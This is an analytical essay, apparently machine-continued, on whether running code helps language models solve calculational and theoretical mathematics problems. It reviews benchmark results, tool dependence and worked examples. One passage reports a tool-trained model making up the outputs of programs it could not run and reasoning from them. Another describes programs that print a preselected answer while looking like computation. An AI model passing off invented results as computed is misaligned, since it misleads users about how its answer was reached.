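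Another weakness is that feasible support requires only a positive probability. Under a literal reading, a weak model and a strong one with the same budget, tool and set of tokens have the same feasible support, because each assigns some probability to every text. The theorem therefore describes what fits in the budget rather than what a model is likely to write. If a model almost never writes a correct graph search, it gains little from having enough budget for one.

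Neither theorem covers problems that involve no long calculation and no output to guess, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes.

### A calculation that keeps growing

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested how models' performance changes as a calculation gets longer. In their task, a hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a list of terms. A term equals 1 if four particular digits of the row are all 1, and the rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 example rows with their outputs, and has to identify the next term.

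To do this, the model can evaluate the g known terms on each row, cancel their effect on the output, and look for a term that explains what remains. There are always 32 rows and 220 possible answers. But evaluating every known term on every row takes 480 evaluations when g is 15, and 8,160 when g is 255. Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with these numbers of correct answers:

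| Known terms (g) | Sol, words only | Sol, with code | Opus, words only | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. If they count as failures, its score at g = 255 is 88%.)

Unlike the random oracle, this task gives the model all the information it needs. Yet without an interpreter, two strong models that often succeeded at g = 15 almost always failed at g = 127, and at g = 255 they did about as well as random guessing. The result fits the length argument, but it doesn't show that limited length caused the drop, because mistakes along the way could have caused it too.

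Two models that had a working program in their context still needed an interpreter to run it. Koplow and colleagues let two smaller Qwen3 thinking models solve a step with code at g = 31. They then left the successful program and its output in the text, disabled execution and asked for the next term. In 500 trials each, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.4%, about the rate of random guessing. Giving the models three chances to revise their answers didn't help.

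### Up to 256 attempts at each problem

For their own experiment, Lin and Xu used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy to reason with code and another to reason only in words, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and 10,000 training problems. The tests were the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 30 from 2025, and 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The pass@k scores, in percent, were:

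| k | AIME 2024, code | AIME 2024, words | AIME 2025, code | AIME 2025, words | Omni-MATH, code | Omni-MATH, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 51.5 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the gaps at k = 256, two problems for 2024 and three for 2025, are weak evidence. Luck also matters with that many attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 tries.

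On Omni-MATH, with 256 attempts per problem, the model with code solved 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and missed 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Both models solved 341, and neither solved the remaining 83. The model with code also had an advantage on problems classed as abstract, though a smaller one.

The text-only model could probably solve some of the 79 problems gained with code, just at a low rate, although Lin and Xu conclude that code breaks a ceiling on what the model can do. The text-only model's score was still rising when the experiment stopped, from 65.8% at 128 attempts to 68.4% at 256. It needed 8 attempts to match the score that the model with code reached in one, and 256 to match the score that model reached in 8. A problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts, on average, has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256.

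It is also unclear whether the text-only model behind these scores was trained. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model with reinforcement learning, but in the pass@k comparison they label the baseline "Qwen3 8B", the name of the model before this training, and describe only the tool model as trained. If the baseline was untrained, some of the apparent benefit of code may come from the training. This is likely to matter most at k = 1. According to earlier research that Lin and Xu cite, text-only reinforcement learning improves single attempts, but the original model often solves more problems when both get many attempts. At k = 256, an untrained baseline might therefore be harder to beat than a trained one.

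The cap of 16,384 tokens on each response is a more definite problem for the baseline. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 15,136 reasoning tokens on AIME 2024 under a limit of 32,768, and that five of its 30 attempts reached even that limit. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 42.6% on AIME 2025 with a limit of 16K tokens, which cut off 55.7% of its responses, and 68.5% with a limit of 64K, which cut off 1.2%.

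A response cut off before it finishes usually has no final answer, so it can't be correct. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an alternative, which stops the reasoning at a set length and inserts an instruction to answer from the work so far. Lin and Xu mention only a maximum response length. Their text-only model trailed the model with code by 17 points on AIME 2025 at k = 1, less than the 26 points that Qwen3-4B gained from a higher limit. A higher limit might have closed much of the gap, although it could have helped the model with code too.

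Text-only training also improves results more when the token limit is higher. In *UloRL* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 32K-token limit raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 70.9% to 73.5% on AIME 2025, while a 96K limit raised it to 81.6%. Lin and Xu's experiment is still a valid test of what fits in 16,384 tokens, but that cap makes it weak evidence about what a text-only model can do with a larger budget.

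In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B in words and with an interpreter before any reinforcement learning, so training can't explain the difference between the two. They also tested versions trained with reinforcement learning. The pass@k curves on AIME and on OlymMATH, another olympiad-level set, were higher with code. At large k, the model with code but without reinforcement learning did best.

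Bai and colleagues present the pass@k results only as curves, but they give average scores for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Running code raised its accuracy from 8.1% to 25.8% on AIME 2024, from 5.0% to 18.8% on AIME 2025 and from 3.4% to 18.4% on OlymMATH.

Code also kept responses short. After reinforcement learning with tools, the model that Bai and colleagues trained averaged 34.4% across the three sets, using 1,726 tokens per response. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length in words, averaged 44.7% with 13,831 tokens. The model using code therefore reached about three-quarters of the accuracy with an eighth of the tokens. Bai and colleagues also report that their model matched Qwen3-8B, which averaged 33.0%. But they limited Qwen3-8B to 10K tokens, and its responses averaged 9,705, so the limit probably cut off most of them.

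### Working without the interpreter

Cheng and colleagues found that access to a tool can lower a model's score even when the model barely uses it. This weakens the argument that a tool does no harm because the model can always ignore it. On BeyondAIME, a set of contest problems harder than those in the AIME, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% without a tool and 58.0% with Python available, even though it made almost no calls in 400 attempts. Its pass@4 fell from 79% to 68%. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues infer that prompting such models to use tools easily disrupts their reasoning.

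Training with tools might make a model depend on them. In a May 2025 preprint, Bai and colleagues report a significant drop in pass@k when their trained model had to work without the interpreter, though they again show this only as a curve. They conclude that the model had come to rely on running code. The version published at AAAI in 2026 omits this finding and uses the same condition label for a different model, trained with text-only reinforcement learning.

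The preprint's description of the test is also ambiguous, because it mentions both "text-based reasoning" and removing the execution of code, which are different conditions. A model whose instructions offer an interpreter may write a program that never runs, while a model with no tool in its instructions can try to solve the problem in words. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) draws this distinction for models that crop and zoom images. Offering a tool and then blocking it exaggerates the tool's value, because the measured difference includes the effect of the disruption.

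Cheng and colleagues give clearer evidence of dependence on tools. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on worked solutions that all used tools, then tested it without them. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses were cut off at the length limit. The model often wrote programs anyway, made up their outputs and continued from those.

Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised the score without code to 49.0% and reduced the share of unfinished responses to 19%, while accuracy with tools changed little. After further reinforcement learning, the final model scored 58.5% without code and 71.3% with code on BeyondAIME. Its score without code was now higher than the original model's on that benchmark, but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (79.2% compared with 82.5%).

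Other training methods may avoid the loss. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models had almost the same GSM8K scores without tools before and after training in tool use. One went from 91.6% to 91.4% and the other from 85.3% to 85.6%. But GSM8K problems need only a few short calculations, so they may be too easy to expose the kind of dependence that appeared on BeyondAIME.

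## Questions that leave the program nothing to compute

The model that Cheng and colleagues trained only on solutions with code kept writing programs when nothing could run them. With a theoretical question, by contrast, the interpreter works but has nothing to calculate. A model that must answer in code can still write a program that runs without errors. It may put its reasoning in the comments and print an answer it has already chosen, or test a few cases of a statement that covers infinitely many.

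### An answer chosen before the program runs

Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *MAmmoTH*, use a formal-logic question as an example of a type that programs handle badly. It asks for the best translation of "Some CEO is wealthier than everyone". Cx means that x is a CEO, Px that x is a person, and Wxy that x is wealthier than y. In modern notation, the options are:

- A: ∃x [Cx ∧ ∀y (Py ∧ Wxy)]
- B: ∃x [Cx → ∀y (Py → Wxy)]
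- C: ∃x [Cx ∧ ∀y (Py → Wxy)]
- D: ∀x [Px → ∃y (Cy → Wxy)]

Here ∃x means "there is an x", ∀y means "for every y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

The standard answer is C. "Everyone" refers only to people, so the formula needs the conditional "if y is a person, then x is wealthier than y." Option A requires everything to be a person, so a single bicycle makes it false. Options B and D are true if the world contains anything that isn't a CEO.

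A model that must answer with a program could write this:

```python
# "Some CEO": there is an x that is a CEO and ...
# "everyone": for every y, if y is a person, then ...
# Only option C combines the two.
print("C")
```

The whole argument is in the comments, which Python ignores. If the model had settled on A, the program would have printed A.

A program could prove with a short search that options A and C mean different things. In a world with two objects, eight yes-or-no facts decide which objects are CEOs, which are people, and which are wealthier than which (counting each object's comparison with itself). That makes 256 possible worlds, and the two formulas have different truth values in 104 of them. But the search can't show which formula matches the English sentence. For that, somebody would first have to express the sentence's meaning in code, which is the translation the question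 asks for.

### A few cases in place of a general statement

Abstract algebra provides examples of the other problem. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the whole numbers with addition. The rule must be associative, there must be an identity element e that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Suppose that in some group, combining any element with itself gives e. Does it follow that ab = ba for all a and b? A model might test the claim like this:

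```python
group = range(16)   # combined with ^, bitwise "exclusive or"
print(all(a ^ b == b ^ a for a in group for b in group))
```

The program prints True, but it has tested only one group, with 16 elements. The proof that a group is commutative whenever every element is its own inverse is shorter than the program. The inverse of ab is b⁻¹a⁻¹, so in such a group ab = (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ = ba.

Now suppose instead that combining three copies of any element gives e. Every such group with fewer than 27 elements also satisfies ab = ba, so a program that tested all of them would print True again, even though the general claim is now false. One counterexample has 27 elements: the 3 × 3 matrices with 1s on the diagonal, 0s below it and any of 0, 1 or 2 above it, where each entry of a product is replaced by its remainder on division by 3.

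A slightly larger search would have found the counterexample. Code can therefore help with a theoretical question by supplying examples, which may partly explain why Lin and Xu's model also did better with code on abstract contest problems.

### Programs that calculate little or nothing

Models write programs like the one that prints "C" even when there is something to calculate. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, examined programs for two sets of problems. From ASDiv, a set of grade-school problems, they kept the harder types, such as finding a greatest common divisor. MATH500 contains harder problems, up to the level of high-school competitions. They sorted the programs into six classes, of which the first three below rest on mathematical rules:

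- Conceptual programs call a library function for the relevant concept.
- Primitive programs solve simple problems with basic operations.
- From-scratch programs write out the steps that a library function would perform.
- Brute-force programs try every possible value, with no mathematics to narrow the search.
- Disorganized programs contain an incoherent mix of steps.
- No-logic programs return an answer without any code that works it out. This class includes programs that reason only in comments.

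The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each class for three of the models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open models Qwen2.5 7B and StarCoder2 15B.

| Class | GPT-4o mini, ASDiv | Qwen2.5, ASDiv | StarCoder2, ASDiv | GPT-4o mini, MATH500 | Qwen2.5, MATH500 | StarCoder2, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 90.5 | 91.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.6 | 10.0 |
| Primitive | 96.5 | 78.3 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 54.2 | 17.1 |
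| From scratch | 86.3 | 89.4 | 76.4 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Brute force | 77.7 | 100 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 25.0 |
| Disorganized | 93.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 64.2 | 23.5 | 8.3 |
| No logic | 85.7 | 100 | 61.5 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 46.1 |

On MATH500, the models wrote about half as many conceptual programs as on ASDiv and about twice as many brute-force and no-logic ones. The no-logic programs from StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned the answer immediately, while those from GPT-4o mini often solved the problem in comments.

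StarCoder2 was right 46.1% of the time on MATH500 when its program calculated nothing, and only 10% of the time when it called a library function. Al-Khalili and colleagues suspect the model had memorized answers, but models may instead skip the calculation mainly on problems that are easy for them. The two kinds of program were written for different problems, so these figures can't show how StarCoder2 would have done on the problems where its program calculated nothing if it had calculated something.

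The classes are also approximate. A simple classifier assigned them from features of the code, such as the number of function calls. It agreed with human labels on 81% of the ASDiv programs set aside to test it and was worst at recognizing disorganized programs. Of the 16 programs it put in that class for GPT-4o mini on ASDiv, 14 belonged in other classes, which explains the implausible 93.7%.

Some programs calculate only part of the answer. In one example from the labelling guidelines, the problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of which is twice the other. The model solves the equations itself and writes 4 and 8 into the program, which only calls a library function to find the divisor.

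Even when a program does all the calculating, the model must choose the right concept. Al-Khalili and colleagues read 20 faulty conceptual programs from StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 and found that 18 used the wrong concept. Some programs that Llama wrote from scratch found a greatest common divisor when the question required a least common multiple, or the reverse.

### Training on words, programs or both

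The best-known evidence that programs suit some questions badly comes from the MAmmoTH project of September 2023. Yue and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. One learned from solutions in words, one from programs, and one from both. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Answer format | Before training | Words only | Programs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
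| GSM8K | open | 14.6 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| MATH | open | 2.5 | 9.9 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| NumGLUE | open | 29.9 | 37.1 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| SVAMP | open | 34.5 | 48.5 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics | open | 6.0 | 9.5 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| SimulEq | open | 5.0 | 17.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| AQuA | multiple choice | 30.3 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| SAT | multiple choice | 26.8 | 34.1 | 25.9 | 42.7 |
| MMLU mathematics | multiple choice | 29.8 | 39.8 | 28.3 | 42.6 |

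On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained on solutions written as programs scored 28.9%, and the one trained on solutions in words scored 9.9%. On AQuA and the MMLU mathematics questions, the model trained on words scored higher, and the model trained on programs did slightly worse than Llama 2 did before either kind of training. Training on both kinds of solution recovered the losses.

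Yue and colleagues conclude that solutions in words preserve general reasoning skills, which the model needs for abstract questions that programs handle badly. But AQuA's questions are in the style of the GRE and GMAT admissions tests, and many are ordinary algebra. The MMLU questions do include formal logic and abstract algebra, but their single combined score doesn't show whether the losses came from those subjects.

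The answer format fits the pattern better. The model trained on programs did worse than the one trained on words in all three multiple-choice tests and better in the other six. A program usually outputs a value, which must then be matched to an option. When an answer named no option, Yue and colleagues asked the model to find the closest one. A model trained only on programs may be bad at this matching, which is done in words, even when its calculation is correct.

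Answer options can also help a model that reasons in words. In *LLMs Are Not Intelligent Thinkers*, Gholami Davoodi, Mousavi Davoudi and Pezeshkpour (2024) tested GPT-4 without code on 1,958 textbook questions. It scored 54.0% with the options and 38.1% without them. It solved none of the linear programming optimization problems without options, but did well with them by picking the largest or smallest value. Options don't help a program that calculates its answer from the question alone.

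The training data differed in size as well as form. There were about 184,000 solutions in words, including 90,000 from AQuA's own training set, but only about 69,000 programs, of which roughly 35,000 came from AQuA or a dataset derived from it. In another experiment in the paper, Yue and colleagues added the AQuA material to a smaller training mix. The AQuA score rose from 26.2% to 46.9%, SAT from 29.3% to 42.3% and MMLU from 28.7% to 43.1%, while GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP changed by less than one point. The added material therefore sharply raised scores on the same three multiple-choice tests, although SimulEq, which has open answers, also gained 15 points.

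The model trained on both kinds of solution allows a more direct test, because the researchers could tell it which kind to write. It scored 43.3% on AQuA, 39.1% on SAT and 44.6% on MMLU using only programs, compared with 43.7%, 32.7% and 39.9% using only words. Requiring programs therefore did little or no harm on these tests. Some of the programs may have only printed a choice, which would make the result weaker evidence that calculation helped, but it would still show that the program format didn't hinder the model.

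For the scores in the "Both" column, the model first writes a program and answers in words only if the program fails to run. This raised the average over the nine tests from 46.1% with programs alone to 47.9%. The fallback to words can't correct the typical failure on a theoretical question, in which the program runs but prints the wrong letter.

The paper's own examples also weaken its case. It shows three solutions in words to questions that supposedly suit words better than programs, and two of them are wrong. The solution to the CEO question chooses A. Another question asks for the range of

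x = (n² + 2√n(n + 4) + 16) / (n + 4√n + 4)

when n is between 36 and 72. This simplifies to n − 2√n + 4, which runs from 28 to about 59, so the option 25 < x < 64 is correct. The solution in words gets a sign wrong, makes an arithmetic mistake and chooses "None of these". A short program that evaluated x over the range would have shown that an option fits. The third question asks which set of lengths can't be the sides of an isosceles triangle. The solution in words is correct, but a program could check the lengths just as easily.

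### Results by subject and type of answer

Other early studies broke down their results in ways that bear on the question. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *TheoremQA*, collected 800 university-level questions that each require a theorem, and tested models with chain-of-thought and program-of-thought. Programs raised GPT-4's score from 43.8% to 52.4%. The results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT by type of answer, in percent, were:

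| Answer type | GPT-4, words | GPT-4, programs | ChatGPT, words | ChatGPT, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 36.7 | 50.7 | 22.3 | 35.0 |
| Whole number | 40.3 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| List of numbers | 37.0 | 39.7 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| True or false | 74.6 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| Multiple choice | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 38.9 |

Most of the benefit came from questions with decimal answers, where exact calculation matters most. Scores on true-or-false questions, which are closer to asking whether a general statement holds, changed little. The multiple-choice row is weak evidence. Judging from the scores, there were probably only 18 such questions, so ChatGPT's drop amounts to two fewer correct answers.

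GPT-4 gained about 15 points in physics and in finance, 8 in mathematics, and less than 1 in computer science and electrical engineering. Even the mathematics questions mostly require applying a theorem rather than proving one. Chen and colleagues had experts rewrite questions so a computer could check the answers, for example by asking for the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) instead of the matrix itself. Such changes also turn a question into one that a program can answer.

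Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *MathCoder*, trained models to alternate between words and code. The models did best on algebra and prealgebra and struggled with geometry, which the researchers take as a sign that code matters more for questions with a lot of computation. However, their comparison by subject includes only models that write code, so it doesn't show what code adds in each subject. Geometry might be hard for these models without code too. The researchers also report that the models can't solve theorem-proving problems, which they attribute to relying on GPT-4 for training data.

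Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled version of the MAmmoTH comparison in *CoinMath*, using the same 26,000 training questions with solutions in words or in code. On four sets of problems that require concrete calculation, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.0% after training on words, 66.8% after training on code and 67.9% after training on both. For CodeLlama, a model specialized in programming, the averages were 26.9%, 60.2% and 58.6%. Adding solutions in words to the code made little difference for Llama and slightly lowered CodeLlama's average.

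The MAmmoTH results show a similar pattern when separated by answer format. Training on both programs and natural-language reasoning, rather than programs alone, raised the average score by less than 3 points on the six tests with open answers but by almost 16 on the three multiple-choice tests. *CoinMath* can't show whether abstract content or answer format caused the larger gain, because its tests included neither abstract nor multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that code may be less effective for abstract algebra and for understanding theorems, and name these as areas for future work.

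The content of the training programs also matters. *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored programs for complexity by the code's size, nesting, operators and branches, then compared models trained on equal numbers of simple, medium and complex programs. The medium ones worked best, although the differences were small for the largest models. The simplest programs were mostly descriptions in words with very little code, much like the program for the CEO question. The results suggest that such programs make poor training material, at least for the arithmetic word problems tested, but they provide no evidence about theoretical questions.

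### Separating theory from calculation

Few controlled comparisons of words and code use purely theoretical questions. Sorting questions by branch of mathematics doesn't provide such a comparison, because pure and applied topics both include theoretical and computational questions. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues used textbook questions on six pure and six applied topics. With answer options and no code, GPT-4 scored 71.1% on algebra and 62.9% on logic, but 40.6% on operations research, an applied field concerned with finding the best plan or allocation.

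The same researchers tried program-of-thought with GPT-4 on several topics and found that, for most of the problems, writing the program was as hard as solving the problem. One would expect this when the main difficulty is finding the right concept or argument, since the model needs it before it can write a useful program.

Some benchmarks divide questions more usefully. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed *MathBench* to assess theory and application separately. In *PyraMathBench*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues derived 27,215 questions from 7,404 word problems and found models weak at both numerical computation and abstract numerical questions. An interpreter could correct many computational errors, but it isn't clear that it would help a model understand an abstract question.

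Researchers could repeat Tong and colleagues' comparison of words, simulated code and executed code on theoretical questions. All the questions would need the same answer format, to avoid the problem in the MAmmoTH results. Researchers would have to read the programs too, because a program that prints the correct letter without any logic would otherwise count as a success for code. For questions that ask for an argument, they would also have to grade the proofs, since code can damage a written argument without changing the final answer.

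## Using code to experiment on abstract problems

Mathematicians who work on general statements still calculate a great deal. They try small cases before trusting a conjecture, look for counterexamples, and tabulate data to find patterns. A model with a code interpreter can do the same, so code may help with a theoretical question even if the final proof contains no calculation.

The case for using code is strongest with counterexamples, because a single one refutes a general claim. The Jacobian conjecture stated that a polynomial map from a space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The blog essay *the tool is not the author* recounts how the number theorist Levent Alpöge disproved the 87-year-old conjecture in July 2026 by posting a few lines of polynomials.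 A computer algebra system can quickly check such a counterexample by expanding the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then evaluating the map at two different points to confirm that they land in the same place.

Calculation can also reveal a pattern that nobody was looking for. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) describes one in data on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. The curves seem to flock like birds when viewed in the right way. Researchers found this pattern with the help of AI, and mathematicians were still working on a full explanation when the article appeared.

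Sometimes an argument reduces an infinite question to a finite one, and a program can then finish the proof. The claim that no sum of three cubes leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 on division by 9 covers infinitely many sums, but the remainder of a³ + b³ + c³ depends only on the remainders of a, b and c. That leaves 9³ = 729 cases:

```python
R = range(9)
print({(a**3 + b**3 + c**3) % 9 for a in R for b in R for c in R})
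```

The program prints {0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}. Since 4 and 5 are missing, the claim holds for all integers.

### Three ways of using the interpreter

Lin and Xu read their model's solutions and describe three patterns in how it used code. In one, which they call "insight-to-computation transformation", the model reasons in words until it reaches a problem that a program can search. Their example involves a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ and every corner lies on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists.

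The model starts with the angles at the centre of the circle. A side of length a spans an angle of 2·arcsin(a / (2(a + b))), and all the sides together must span a full turn. With x = a/(a + b), this becomes

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

The next step was to find which of the 10,000 pairs have a solution x between 0 and 1, excluding x = 1/2 because it would make the sides equal. No simple formula gives x, so the model wrote a program. For each pair, the program subtracts π from the left side of the equation and evaluates the result near both ends of two intervals, one on each side of 1/2. If the sign changes across an interval, the equation has a solution there. The program counted 940 pairs with a solution.

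A short argument gives the same number. The left side minus π equals (n − 6)π/6 at x = 0 and (m − 6)π/6 at x = 1, and its graph bends upwards in between. If neither m nor n is more than 6, the graph stays below zero between the ends. If one is at most 5 and the other at least 7, the graph must cross zero. If both are at least 6 and one is larger, it stays above zero. So one of m and n has 5 possible values and the other has 94, in either order, for a total of 2 · 5 · 94 = 940. The program's test would miss a graph that dipped below zero and came back within one interval, but the argument shows that this doesn't happen.

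But 940 is too low, because the equation assumes that the centre of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides of about 0.3365, 0.3365 and 0.6635 can be inscribed in a circle of radius 1, the sum of the two side lengths, with the centre outside the triangle. The program rejected this pair, (2, 1). With one long side, m short ones and the centre outside, the condition is m · arcsin(x/2) = arcsin((1 − x)/2), which has a solution for every m from 2 up. The count left out the pairs with m from 2 to 6 and their mirror images, which bring the total to 950. An answer key based on the model's assumption would mark 940 correct. Running the program couldn't expose the missing cases, because the equation already excluded them.

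In the pattern that Lin and Xu call exploration and verification, the model doesn't yet know what to prove, and uses small programs to find out. Their example involves two cubic polynomials that share four positive coefficients, p, q, r and s:

pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r.

The task is to find the largest λ such that, for any choice of coefficients, at least one of the cubics has a complex root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. With all four coefficients equal to 1, the largest ratio |b|/|a| is √3, so λ can't exceed √3. The model then used code to find the roots of the first cubic for three other choices of coefficients. The ratios were about 5.8, practically infinite and about 4.9, all above √3, and the model moved on to a proof.

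The answer, √3, is correct, but what Lin and Xu describe as "a rigorous algebraic proof" is invalid. It treats the term 4qa as positive, although a can be negative, and so wrongly concludes that every non-real root of the first cubic has a ratio above √3. The cubic z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 is a counterexample, since its non-real roots are −1 ± 0.1i, with a ratio of 0.1. For the same coefficients, the second cubic has roots with a ratio of about 5.8, so the answer √3 still holds, but a valid proof has to consider both cubics together. The model's three experiments supported the false claim, and a fourth with these coefficients would have refuted it.

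In the remaining pattern, the model already has a clear method and uses code to carry out a long calculation. In Lin and Xu's example, the model places a triangle on a coordinate grid and uses Python to compute the vectors, lengths and intersections. This is the familiar use of code as a calculator, and the case for code in abstract problems rests mainly on the other two patterns.

### Sorting problems by how algorithmic they are

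To test whether code helps only with problems that resemble textbook algorithms, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the 512 Omni-MATH problems for "algorithmic friendliness". Gemini received each problem with the idea of its solution and scored the problem from 1 to 5. A 5 means a standard algorithm solves the problem almost as stated. A 3 means calculation works well, but only after a significant insight. A 1 means the problem is fundamentally abstract, for example because it requires a formal proof. Most problems fell in the middle of the scale.

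The model with code had its largest lead on problems rated 4 or higher. But it also led by about 9 percentage points at pass@256 on problems rated between 1.0 and 2.5, compared with nearly 14 points over the whole set. Lin and Xu conclude that the benefits of code extend to problems that require abstract insight.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the ratings came from a single model and Lin and Xu report no comparison with human judgments. The solution shown to Gemini could also affect the score, since many problems have both an abstract solution and a computational one. The polygon problem looks abstract when solved with the argument about a graph that bends upwards, but much less so when solved with a loop over 10,000 pairs. If Gemini was shown the abstract solution, it may have rated the problem as abstract even though a program could find the answer.

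Final-answer grading is a more serious limitation. Lin and Xu chose the 512 problems partly because a simple rule could mark their answers, so even a problem rated 1 counted as solved if the final answer was right. The response about the two cubics would pass. Exploration could therefore raise scores by suggesting answers that the model can't justify, and Lin and Xu found exploration especially common in the less algorithmic problems. Only one of the 256 attempts at each problem has to succeed this way. The comparison also has the same token limit and unclear baseline as their other pass@k results, so the 9 points may not all come from running code.

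The result supports the claim that code helps a model find answers to problems whose usual solutions are abstract. Mathematicians would value that too, because someone who knows that the answer is √3 knows what to prove. Human judges would have to grade the arguments for the problems with low scores to determine whether code also helps the model prove its answers.

### Research problems and a computer algebra system

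Contest problems have known solutions that fit on a page or two. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) instead tests 15 models on 133 problems from recent research papers. Each model attempted every problem with and without tools. The tools were SageMath, an open-source computer algebra system that mathematicians use for exploration, and a service that looks up its documentation. A model could make up to 15 tool calls per problem.

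All 15 models solved more problems with tools. The average gain was 9.7 percentage points, and the range was 1.5 to 27.8. These five models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Tokens per problem with tools | Python errors with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 34,000 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 230,000 | 135 |
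| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 556,000 | 206 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | 205,000 | 323 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 39,000 | 313 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest in both conditions. Its gain was ten problems and Kimi's was two, and each model tried each problem only once per condition, so the differences for individual models are uncertain. An improvement in all 15 models is harder to attribute to luck.

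The cause of the improvement is less clear. Models used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens with tools as without. Qwen, which gained the most, generated about 2,300 tokens per problem without tools, and with them, SageMath accounted for 4% of its solving time. Some of its 27.8-point gain may therefore come from a hundredfold increase in text rather than from calculation. Snopov and Magai acknowledge that they can't attribute the gains to the computer algebra system alone, since the prompt, the documentation and the repeated turns changed with it. Giving the model without tools the same number of tokens would separate these effects.

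Many attempts to experiment failed because of ordinary coding errors. SageMath code raised 2,547 errors across the 15 models. The largest group, 786, came from using the wrong type of object, an easy mistake in SageMath because it distinguishes, for example, a polynomial from a symbolic expression that looks identical. Another 664 came from undefined names, often because the model relied on a variable from an earlier call even though each call started a fresh interpreter. Grok 4.3 produced 248 of the 336 syntax errors by writing loops on single lines.

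The interpreter also stopped any call that ran longer than 45 seconds. This happened to 41% of the calls from Claude Sonnet 5, which kept retrying variants of searches that were too large to finish. Models differed much more in their ability to drop a hopeless calculation than in their failure rate. After a failed call, Claude Sonnet 5's next one succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5.

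The strongest models also experimented least. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra typically finished in three or four rounds. Snopov and Magai infer that they mostly used SageMath to check answers they had already worked out. Weaker models often made all 15 calls and searched for the answer by computation, with less success. However, models also take longer and fail more often on hard problems, so the pattern doesn't prove that long searches are useless.

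The gains averaged 18.7 points in combinatorics, where a program can often list every small case, and 2.2 points in the analysis of partial differential equations. Group theory gained 10.4 points on average, but only because weaker models caught up. No model solved more than 44% of the group theory problems, even though SageMath has extensive tools for groups.

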